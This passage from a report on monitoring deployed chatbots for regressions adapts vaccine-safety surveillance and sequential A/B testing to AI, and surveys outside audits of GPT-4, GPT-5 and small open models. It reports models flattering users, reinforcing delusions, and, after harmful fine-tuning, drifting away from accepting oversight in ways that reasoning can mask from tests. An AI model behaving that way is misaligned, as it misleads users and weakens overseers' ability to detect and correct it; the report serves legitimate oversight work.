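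The same study illustrates dilution, in which averaging in unaffected cases makes an effect look smaller. In the comparison restricted to 2003 through 2008, the risk was 2.46 times as high on days 7 to 10 but only 1.44 times as high over the whole 42 days. A regression that affects only one language or type of request would likewise look smaller in a company's overall rate.

On February 27, 2008, a year after the first signal, an expert committee stopped advising doctors to prefer the combined vaccine, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*. The committee also saw interim results from a study by Merck, the manufacturer, with 14,263 children in each group. The study found a 2.3-fold risk, but its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 9.0, so it could not have settled the question alone.

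### Clots after the Janssen vaccine

Passive reporting can be as fast as active surveillance. The FDA authorized Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021. Forty-five days later, on April 13, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause after VAERS, a passive reporting system, received six reports among about 6.8 million doses. The patients had clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count. This combination is very unusual because platelets are the cells that form clots. Doctors also knew what to look for from European reports of similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine. By the time the agencies lifted the pause on April 23, they had confirmed 15 cases of clotting with low platelets among about 8 million doses.

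The Datalink was too small to detect an event this rare, at about one case per million doses. If its nine million members, about 3% of the US population, had received 3% of the doses, they would have accounted for 0.2 of the six cases on average. A voluntary reporting system that covers everyone can be more sensitive to a rare and distinctive event than careful records that cover a few percent of people, but the careful records are better for detecting a modest rise in something common, such as seizures in small children.

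### Searching for unnamed outcomes

The weekly checks on MMRV covered six outcomes chosen in advance. A wider search has to test many possibilities without raising the chance of a false alarm. The MMRV researchers did this for timing, using software that tried every window of 1 to 21 days after vaccination and adjusted the significance level for the hundreds of windows it examined.

The tree-based scan statistic, which Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2003, does something similar for diagnoses. It works as follows:

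1. Arrange all the diagnoses in a tree, with broad groups dividing into narrower ones.
2. For each branch, compare the observed cases with the expected ones using a log likelihood ratio.
3. Note the largest value in the whole tree.
4. Simulate many data sets in which nothing is wrong, and note the largest value in each.
5. Raise an alert if the real value is higher than at least 95% of the simulated ones.

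Because each simulation also searches the entire tree, the comparison already accounts for the number of branches.

The tree helps when a problem is spread over several related categories. A company could sort a chatbot's errors the same way, with one branch for invented sources that divides into books, research papers, court cases and quotations. Suppose each of the four has 10 cases where 5 were expected. Each gives a statistic of only 1.9, but together they have 40 cases where 20 were expected, which gives 7.7. With 200 branches, the threshold would be around 6, so the invented-sources branch would raise an alert and none of its four parts would.

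The outcome must still have a place in the tree. Doctors assign a diagnosis to almost every illness they treat, but chatbot replies have no standard codes, so a new kind of bad behavior might be filed under "other" or get no label at all.

### From patients to users

*Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that monitoring medical AI tools after approval poses similar challenges to monitoring medicines, and that relying on clinicians to report problems voluntarily may lead to under-reporting and delay. It also predicts that harms will be hard to attribute when a tool works in the background, such as software that writes up a doctor's conversations with patients. The article is a call for action and includes no measurements.

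User complaints about a chatbot have the weaknesses of voluntary reports. People complain when a programming tool breaks their code, but someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it. A news story can also quickly multiply complaints. Complaints still helped expose several of the regressions of 2025 and 2026, and they are most useful for detecting rare, strange faults.

Signals need confirmation whether they come from complaints or automatic counts. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 rapid studies of vaccine safety and found that two thirds reported no rigorous follow-up of their signals. A company can confirm a signal much faster than a regulator can. It can have people read the flagged turns, as the vaccine researchers read medical records, and it doesn't have to wait a year for enough data, as those researchers did to accumulate 25,779 doses.

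Chatbot monitoring can also borrow negative controls, which are outcomes that the product can't have affected. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that one test of MaxSPRT on past data from about eight million insurance members detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alert for two drugs included as negative controls. For a chatbot, a natural negative control is the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before seeing any reply. If the topics of first messages shift on the day of an update, the traffic mix has probably changed, which may explain part of a rise in flagged turns.

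Other parts of the analogy are weaker. The Datalink's tests assume that earlier data do not change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". A company violates this assumption if it regrades old turns with a new grader. A vaccine's formula also stays the same for years, while a chatbot may change several times during the 66 days that the table above gives for a 50% rise.

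Establishing causation is also different for a model. Doctors have to ask whether a vaccine caused a seizure, since most seizures have other causes. When a model writes a flattering reply, the source is already known, so investigators only need to find out whether it now writes more of them, and why. But if a user follows the model's bad medical advice and falls ill a week later, the illness happens outside the conversation, and counting turns won't reveal it.

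An AI company has two main advantages over a drug regulator. It records how many replies each version of a model produced, so it can calculate rates directly instead of relying on reporting ratios. It can also give a new version to a random share of users, which no regulator could do with a vaccine already on general sale.

Most of the second advantage disappears when the company moves everyone to the new version, because no unexposed group remains and the only comparison left is with the past, as in the first analysis of MMRV. A self-controlled design can't fully replace the missing group. A vaccine's effect on seizures lasts a few days, so the same child provides both affected and unaffected days within a few weeks. An update stays in place, so each user provides only one period before it and one after, and the update's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed on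 the same date. Keeping a holdback group of 1% of users on the old version would avoid this. On the earlier assumption of 31 billion turns a week, that group would produce about 310 million turns a week.

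## Online experiments that can be checked at any time, 2007 to 2023

Comparing a new version of a model with a holdback group is an A/B test. As in a clinical trial, the company assigns users at random to the new version or the old one and measures both groups over the same period. Web companies were already using such tests to choose page designs when Ron Kohavi and two colleagues at Microsoft published a practical guide to them in 2007.

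Suppose the model flatters in 3% of work turns and 7% of other turns. An update adds half a percentage point to both rates, while the share of turns outside work grows from 53% to 70%. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise of 1.18 points, from 5.12% to 6.30%, which is more than twice the true effect. In an A/B test run after the shift, the old version flatters in 5.80% of turns and the new one in 6.30%, so the difference is the correct half point. Random assignment gives both groups the same traffic mix, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. It also balances factors that nobody recorded, which a statistical correction for the traffic mix can't do.

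### What peeking does to a 5% test

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the results are checked once, but companies watch their experiments on dashboards and want to stop a bad release immediately. In 2026, ABTestly, which sells testing software, simulated 20,000 experiments in which both groups had the same true rate. An ordinary 5% test, checked daily for 28 days, raised at least one false alarm in 27.7% of them.

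Medical statisticians had known for decades that checking results repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives a rate of 19% for 10 looks, 25% for 20 and 32% for 50. With unlimited looks it reaches 100%, because the observed difference keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross the threshold by chance. Miller warned web developers about the problem in 2010 in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* and noted that at least one testing tool automatically stopped experiments at the first significant result.

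A team that checks results every day but always waits for the planned end still has a 5% false-alarm rate. Stopping at the first significant result raises that rate and also exaggerates real effects, because the threshold is easiest to cross when chance has inflated the difference. When ABTestly simulated a true improvement of 10%, the runs that stopped early showed about 20%. Those tests had well under half the data they needed, and the exaggeration is smaller in larger tests.

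Clinical trials usually limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by planning a few looks and setting a stricter threshold for each. With ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. *Let Them Peek* (2026) argues that this approach is more efficient for online experiments too, as long as the number of looks is finite. The approach doesn't cover a company that wants to look at unplanned times or extend a test whose result is unclear.

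### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

With e-values, experimenters can check the results any number of times. An e-value is the money held by an imaginary bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the bettor, who therefore has at most $1 on average, no matter when the betting stops.

Suppose a company grades equal numbers of turns from the old and new versions and flags those that contain flattery. If both versions flatter equally often, a flagged turn is equally likely to come from either. If the rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, the new version produces 5.5/10.5, or 52.4%, of the flagged turns. A bettor who expects this rise multiplies their money by 0.524/0.5, or about 1.048, whenever a flagged turn comes from the new version, and by 0.952 whenever one comes from the old version. If nothing has changed,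 the two multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1.

The company raises an alert if the bettor ever reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If more than one in 20 such bettors reached $20 and stopped, their average would exceed $1, which is impossible if the bets are fair.

If the new version's rate really is 5.5%, the logarithm of the bettor's money grows by about 0.00113 per flagged turn. Reaching ln(20), or 3.0, takes about 2,640 flagged turns on average, which is about 50,000 graded turns across both groups. The fixed-sample test described earlier needed 62,400 graded turns, but it tested for changes in both directions. A fixed-sample test for rises alone would need about 49,000.

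This bettor guessed the size of the rise correctly. A bettor who expected a rise to 7% would bet too aggressively and eventually lose nearly everything, even though the rate had risen. Wald's test and Page's chart have the same problem when the user tunes them to the wrong size. The solution is to divide the initial $1 among many bettors with different guesses and add up their money. The total still can't grow on average if the rate hasn't changed, and the bettors with good guesses make it grow if the rate has.

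Herbert Robbins studied such mixtures around 1970, and *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) adapted them to A/B tests. The paper expressed the result as a p-value, which most dashboards already displayed. An ordinary p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, and it is valid for only one look at the data. An always-valid p-value can be calculated as 1 divided by the most money the bettors have held so far. If that maximum is $20, the p-value is 0.05, and the chance that it ever falls that low without a real change is at most 5%.

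Johari and colleagues applied their sequential test to data from more than 40,000 past experiments on a commercial platform. The test sometimes finished sooner than a fixed-sample test planned for the right effect size, but it could also need two to three times as much data. When the fixed-sample test was planned for an effect size that was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test usually finished much sooner. This second comparison is more relevant to regressions, because nobody knows their size in advance. Both comparisons treat the effect observed in each experiment as the true one. Researchers have since used e-values for other purposes, such as deciding when a grader's scores justify stopping an AI agent partway through a task (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*).

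### How much wider a confidence sequence is

The company can use a confidence sequence to estimate how much worse the model has become, which it can't learn from an alert alone. The sequence gives a range for the true difference and is updated as data arrive. With 95% probability, the range contains the true difference at every point in the test, whereas the guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies at only one sample size. Robbins and colleagues developed the idea in the 1960s, and Howard and colleagues later extended it to data whose distribution isn't fully known. Xie considers this kind of inference a natural fit for language models, partly because people query them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively.

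The software company Adobe built confidence sequences into its testing platform, as Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe. Their formula gives a margin of error of:

margin = standard error × √[(1 + 1/k) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + k))]

Here α is the accepted false-alarm rate, and k is the sample size multiplied by a constant that the company chooses in advance. This constant determines the sample size at which the range is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval. For α = 0.05, this happens when k is about 8.2, where the margin is 3.03 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

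In the flattery example, with 31,200 graded turns per group, the ordinary margin is ±0.35 percentage points and the confidence sequence's margin is ±0.54, about 55% wider. With ten times as many turns and the same constant, the sequence's margin would be 3.25 standard errors. Measured in standard errors, the margin therefore stays fairly close to its best value over a wide range of sample sizes.

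In simulations, Maharaj and colleagues found that a confidence sequence needed two to three times the sample of a fixed-sample test for the same power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would then take roughly 62,000 to 94,000 graded turns per group. A company with billions of turns can meet this requirement for common behaviors, but the larger sample is a bigger problem when data are scarce. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial with 200 pupils per group in which a fixed-sample test detected a modest effect 52% of the time, while tests based on e-values detected it 17% to 21% of the time.

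Maharaj and colleagues also compared the methods on 2,089 real experiments. An ordinary test with continuous monitoring found an effect in 901, and the confidence sequence confirmed 593 of those. The researchers present the other 308 as evidence of mistakes caused by peeking. Because the true effects are unknown, some of the 308 may have been real effects that the confidence sequence missed because its range is wider.

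### Alerts for a change on an unknown date

An A/B test starts when the new version does, so the company knows when a change might have happened, but a fault in the serving software could appear on any later day. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extended the betting approach to changes that begin at an unknown time.

In their method, a new bettor arrives with $1 at every graded turn and bets that the rate has just risen. The company tracks the total money held by all the bettors. After n turns they have brought in n dollars, so if nothing has changed, the total is at most n dollars on average. If the company raises an alert when the total reaches $10 million, false alarms must therefore be at least 10 million turns apart on average. The company doesn't need to track each bettor separately, because it can update the total after every turn:

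new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier

Suppose a grader gives each turn a score from 0 to 1, and the average score should normally be no higher than 0.01. A suitable multiplier is:

multiplier = 1 + 0.202 × (score − 0.01)

A score of 1 gives a multiplier of 1.2 and a score of 0 gives 0.998, the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test of 1% against 1.2%. The formula also handles intermediate scores, such as 0.4 for a mildly flattering reply, without a model of how often each score occurs. It requires only that the expected score, given everything that came before, never exceeds 0.01 while the AI model is working normally. If the company isn't sure whether its baseline is 1% or 1.1%, it can set the ceiling at 1.1% and accept slower detection.

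Shin and colleagues demonstrated such a detector on eight seasons of basketball scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that the team would never win or lose by more than 80 points and that its average margin was initially −1 or lower, without specifying a distribution for the margins. The detector raised an alert during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

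Tracking only the richest bettor's money instead of the total is a version of Page's cumulative sum chart. With yes-or-no labels and a threshold of $10 million, tracking the total detects a rise from 1% to 1.2% after about 37,000 graded turns on average, while tracking the richest bettor takes about 80,000. Page's chart can be as fast with a lower threshold, but calculating that threshold requires a good model of the data before the change. Without one, Shin and colleagues recommend using the total.

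Clustered flags invalidate the guarantee here too, because right after one flag, the chance of another exceeds the ceiling on the expected score. A shift in the traffic mix can also push the flag rate over the ceiling. The company can avoid this by having the bettors bet on the difference between the new version and a holdback group. Shin and colleagues describe detectors for two streams of data that are alike before the change and may drift over time, as long as they drift together. Dependence between turns requires a unit of analysis other than the single turn.

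### Users as the independent unit

A/B tests usually assign model versions to users rather than to individual turns, because switching versions mid-conversation would be confusing and would mix the versions' effects. Turns from the same user are not independent, so the test has to treat each user as one independent observation.

If the company grades m turns from each user and the correlation between two turns from the same user is r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent turns. With 26 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 2.25 times as large, so the test needs about 70,000 graded turns per group instead of 31,200. A company that ignores the correlation will underestimate the standard error by a third, and its 5% test will give false alarms 19% of the time even if it checks the results only once. Grading one turn from each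 user avoids this problem.

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe a method used at the ride-hailing company Uber to estimate standard errors without storing every event. The system divides users at random into ten parts and recalculates the average ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The more the ten results differ, the larger the standard error. They tested the method on a week of real data by splitting users into two groups with no difference between them and checking every hour. A sequential test that treated observations as independent gave too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept them below 5%.

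Repeatedly checking an ordinary test's results raises its false alarm rate, even if the test accounts for repeated observations from the same user. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent made several choices. Ordinary tests that accounted for the repeated choices still gave far too many false alarms when the researchers checked the results after every ten respondents. The always-valid version kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

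Data from before the experiment can reduce the variance. If some users always receive more flattery than others, the company can subtract the part of each user's current rate that their earlier rate predicts. This doesn't bias the comparison, because random assignment gives both groups the same earlier rates on average. If the correlation between earlier and current rates is c, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − c², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of users needed. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) combines such adjustments with continuous checking.

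The adjustment works well for measures such as messages per week, which companies record for everyone, but helps much less with behavior that is graded only occasionally. With one graded turn per user and the correlation of 0.05 assumed above, lasting differences between users account for only 5% of the variance, so even perfect knowledge of users' past behavior would reduce the required sample by at most 5%.

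### Canary tests and staged rollouts

In a canary test, a company gives a release to a small share of users first, so that a fault harms few people. Netflix runs canary tests as randomized experiments, in which one group receives the new version of its app and a control group receives the existing one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report two cases in which a sequential test caught a faulty release. In one, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were taking longer to start. In the other, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. The company's earlier fixed-sample tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

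Netflix's test compares the whole distribution of waiting times, not just the average. A release can leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits longer, which matters most to people with slow connections. Similarly, a chatbot update might make most replies slightly less flattering and a few much more flattering.

The test can also end with a finding that the versions are similar enough. Lindon and colleagues' method lets developers set a tolerance, and the test stops once the confidence sequence rules out any larger difference. Not getting an alert is weaker evidence of similarity. With the ±0.54-point margin calculated above, a company that observed no difference in flattery still couldn't rule out a half-point rise. Ruling out a quarter-point rise would take about 140,000 graded turns per group, again assuming no observed difference.

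A staged rollout extends the canary test to larger and larger groups. In Uber's example schedule, the new version goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. On each of the first four days, a control group of the same size keeps the old version, and the system alerts the developers if an important metric gets worse.

The equal group sizes prevent changes in the flattery rate from day to day from looking like a difference between versions. Suppose the rate is 4% on weekdays and 6% on weekends for both versions. A company gives the new version to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and uses everyone else as the control group. The new version's combined rate is then 5.96% and the old version's is 4.67%, only because a larger share of the new version's turns come from Saturday. If the groups are the same size each day, their combined rates are equal.

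If a chatbot update caused five more harmful turns per 100,000, a 1% stage would limit the harm to about 2,200 extra harmful turns a day, compared with 220,000 at full release. Even that stage would produce plenty of turns, but grading them would take longer than collecting them, so the company shouldn't expect to detect small changes in behavior at Netflix's speed. A one-minute test also includes only the people online in that minute.

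### Slow effects and the cost of a holdback group

An A/B test measures only what the company records. If users prefer flattering replies and the company tracks only ratings and usage, a regression can look like an improvement, as it did in OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Short tests also miss effects that develop slowly. Suppose a new version gradually encourages people to seek approval, so that flattery rises steadily by half a point over ten weeks. The average rise during the first week is only 0.025 points. Detecting it would take about 12 million graded turns per group, nearly 400 times as many as detecting the full half point.

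Uber's example schedule leaves no control group once everyone has the new version. Holding back 1% of users would allow the comparison to continue for months. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would go without improvements, including any safety fixes, while the company paid to keep running the old model. If the company released several updates in the meantime, it could measure only their combined effect and couldn't tell which one caused a regression. Starting a new holdback group with each update would separate their effects, but running several groups at once would cost more.

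A holdback group also can't reveal a fault that affects both versions equally. If the old and new models run on the same faulty serving software, both may get worse while the difference between them stays at zero. The company still needs a control chart of the overall rate to detect the decline.

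## Testing a deployed model from outside with fixed questions, 2023 to 2026

Customers, researchers and regulators can test a deployed model by asking it the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. They usually don't have the sample of users' conversations needed for a control chart, or the control over which version each user gets that an A/B test requires. The traffic mix can't distort the comparison, because the questions stay the same, and nobody has to read a private conversation.

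### The dispute over GPT-4

Within months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI had made it worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. The June version of GPT-4 was far worse at deciding whether a number was prime. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version skipped it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

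Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not. Because the original test used only primes, this change showed up as a collapse in accuracy.

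In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled nearly every number composite, including 97.6% of the primes, so its score depended heavily on the choice of questions. It would have scored 99.8% on composites alone and 2.4% on primes alone.

The revised results also suggest that the March version did more than guess. An accuracy of 84.0% means 840 correct answers, so even if it got all 500 primes right, it also correctly classified at least 340 composites. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from a range where about 95% have a factor below 30, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with such small factors, which left only hard ones.

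Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4's March and June versions 50 easy programming exercises and checked whether the output ran and passed the tests exactly as written. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in marks that chat windows use for formatting. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the fall from 52% to 10% is about five standard errors, but the rise from 52% to 70% is only 1.9, so 50 exercises are too few to show that GPT-4 had become better at programming.

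Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that the paper contained no evidence of lost ability. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The distinction between changed behavior and lost ability matters for repair, since a customer can strip formatting marks with a few lines of code but can't restore a lost ability. It matters less for detection because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a change in behavior can break a customer's product even if the model's abilities are intact.

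The exchange showed that a test needs questions that don't all have the same correct answer and should grade format separately from content. It also needs a measure of how often an unchanged model answers the same question differently. On opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues could tell that most of this was not chance because they had also asked each version the same questions twice. Between those two runs, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed.

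Fixed questions also let evaluators compare two versions of a model question by question. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right, which gives the net fall of 4.2 points. The variance of the change per question is then about 0.12, compared with 0.26 if each version had answered a different random set of questions. Pairing the answers would therefore cut the number of questions needed to detect such a fall by more than half.

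In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described another problem, contamination. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a later version may score higher without having improved.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Many tests don't need correct answers at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Their test works like this:

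1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to a reference model and to the service being tested, and collect about 10 answers per prompt from each.
2. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same word or character.
3. Add the average count within the reference answers to the average within the service's answers, and subtract twice the average between the two groups.
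4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate. Raise an alert if the real result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose two answers from the same group match at 12 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different groups match at 10. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If the models were identical, the result would average zero. The reference can also be the same service at an earlier date, for which the tester needs only stored answers.

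In simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over repeated requests. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly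 checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. Hourly monitoring requires a strict threshold, because a test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year for a service that never changed.

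Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for the rest. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response, because a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the model's text.

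This sensitivity has a drawback for detecting regressions, since a change of chip or a harmless update can also raise an alert. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference in answers accounted for only 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy on programming tasks (R² = 0.39). Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of GPT-5 and other models, warns that a pass applies only to the prompts in the test.

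Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one chosen behavior. They send each prompt to the old and new models and have a program score both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary bettor, like those in the e-value tests described earlier, then bets that the scores differ. After each prompt, the bettor's money changes by the factor:

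multiplier = [1 + f(old score) − f(new score)] / e^ε

A small neural network learns the function f from earlier answers. For example, f might be 0.2 for a harmless answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. If only the new model gives a toxic answer to a prompt, the money is then multiplied by 1.4, before the division. As before, the tester raises an alert when the money reaches $20.

The tolerance ε lets the tester ignore small changes. If the average difference between f(old score) and f(new score) is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. This never exceeds the denominator, e^ε, so the bettor can't expect to profit. The tolerance also slows detection of larger changes, because dividing by e^ε after each prompt reduces the bettor's money. With ε = 0.0038, one of the values the researchers used, the division alone reduces it by a factor of 45 over 1,000 prompts.

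Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from three small open models. When set to tolerate no difference from the original model, their test detected even the least altered versions of Llama almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model. In another trial, the test took about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama from a model that was much better at translation. The researchers note that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden behavior that ordinary prompts never trigger.

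### How small a change a question set can detect

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treated a set of questions as a measuring instrument that needs checking before its results can be trusted. One set had 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access or resources beyond what its task required. Another had 30 questions about accepting human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases, and a grader labeled the answers as aligned (showing the wanted behavior) or not aligned.

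Kaplan began with a null test, in which every model version answered each paraphrase twice. The true difference between the two rounds was zero, but the measured difference on self-interest was typically about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, with the grader contributing 2% to 16%, so more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would. (Grader errors that change over time are a separate problem.)

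The minimum detectable change depended on how often the model already gave the aligned answer. The last column of this table applies the formula from the first section to 360 independent answers per version, the number Kaplan collected:

| Model | Aligned answers on self-interest | Minimum detectable change, Kaplan | Simple formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
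| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 points | 10.1 points |

Changes are easier to detect when p is near 95% because the variance, p(1 − p), is smaller there. Pairing the answers improves precision further. Paraphrases reduce precision because answers to the same question are correlated, like turns from the same user. This correlation tripled the variance in some comparisons. Kaplan therefore treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

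These changes are large compared with this report's example of a half-point rise in flattery. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the change, so detecting a half-point change at a 95% aligned rate would take about 1,200 questions instead of 30. Running them would be cheap, but someone would have to write 1,200 different questions that measure the same thing.

Averaging over many behaviors can also dilute a change in one of them enough to hide it, just as averaging over users or languages can. In a preliminary run, a harmful version of Qwen scored about 18 points lower on self-interest, but its average over seven behaviors fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

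### Known doses, and a change that reasoning hid

To check that the questions could detect a real change, Kaplan trained versions of both models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. Kaplan always compared these versions with one trained only on correct advice, because any further training can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

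The table gives the fall in aligned answers on the self-interest questions, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave aligned answers about as often as the one trained on correct advice, with a difference of about three points at most. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. In a separate experiment, also with 75% harmful answers, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop in aligned answers from 21 points to 5.

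The model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first, or that reasoning can restore the effect of its original safety training, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

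The practical risk for a company is that a setting changes after the test, as Claude Code's default reasoning effort did in 2026. If training has already shifted a model's behavior, an operator who changes such a setting could expose users to a regression that the release tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models, since Kaplan tested only two small open ones and deliberately gave them far more harmful data than an accidental fault would probably involve.

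The servers were another source of error. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points from one server instance to another, which is as large as the smallest change the test could detect. Some of this variation may have come from the grading, since one difference of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position.

A company can avoid the problem by running both versions on the same machines, but an outside tester can't choose which machine answers. The best an outsider can do is repeat the questions on many days and judge changes against the variation between days rather than within one day.

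### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a change too large for such details to matter much. They used 14 opening messages, some from an imaginary user who showed signs of mania or was drawn to conspiracy theories. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and a grader counted good behaviors, such as suggesting professional help, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. Stronger examples of either kind counted for more.

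The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model through its API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from a run of the same 14 openings in mid-August, shortly after the model's release. Bad behaviors outnumbered good ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the good ones far outnumbered the bad. GPT-4o's scores were about the same in both rounds, so a change in the grader or the simulated user is unlikely to explain the difference.

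According to OpenAI's documentation, this API name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the company could update the model without renaming it. Two tests can't show when the change happened or whether it came in one step. The change was an improvement, but anyone who relied on the August result would have missed a decline too.

This test would have missed a small regression. In October, GPT-5's score for bad behavior averaged 1.95 per turn, with a standard error of 0.65. If two rounds are treated as independent, the minimum detectable change is 2.8 × √2 × 0.65, or about 2.6, so the score would have to more than double. The 280 turns in each round add little precision because they come from only 14 conversations.

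Kirgis and colleagues also had assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. GPT-4o scored 7.4 for bad behavior there, compared with 12.7 through the API, and suggested outside help about 40 times as often. The system prompt, safety filters or other parts of the product may account for these differences. An outsider who tests only the API could therefore miss a regression in ChatGPT, or report one that its users never experience.

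### What fixed questions miss

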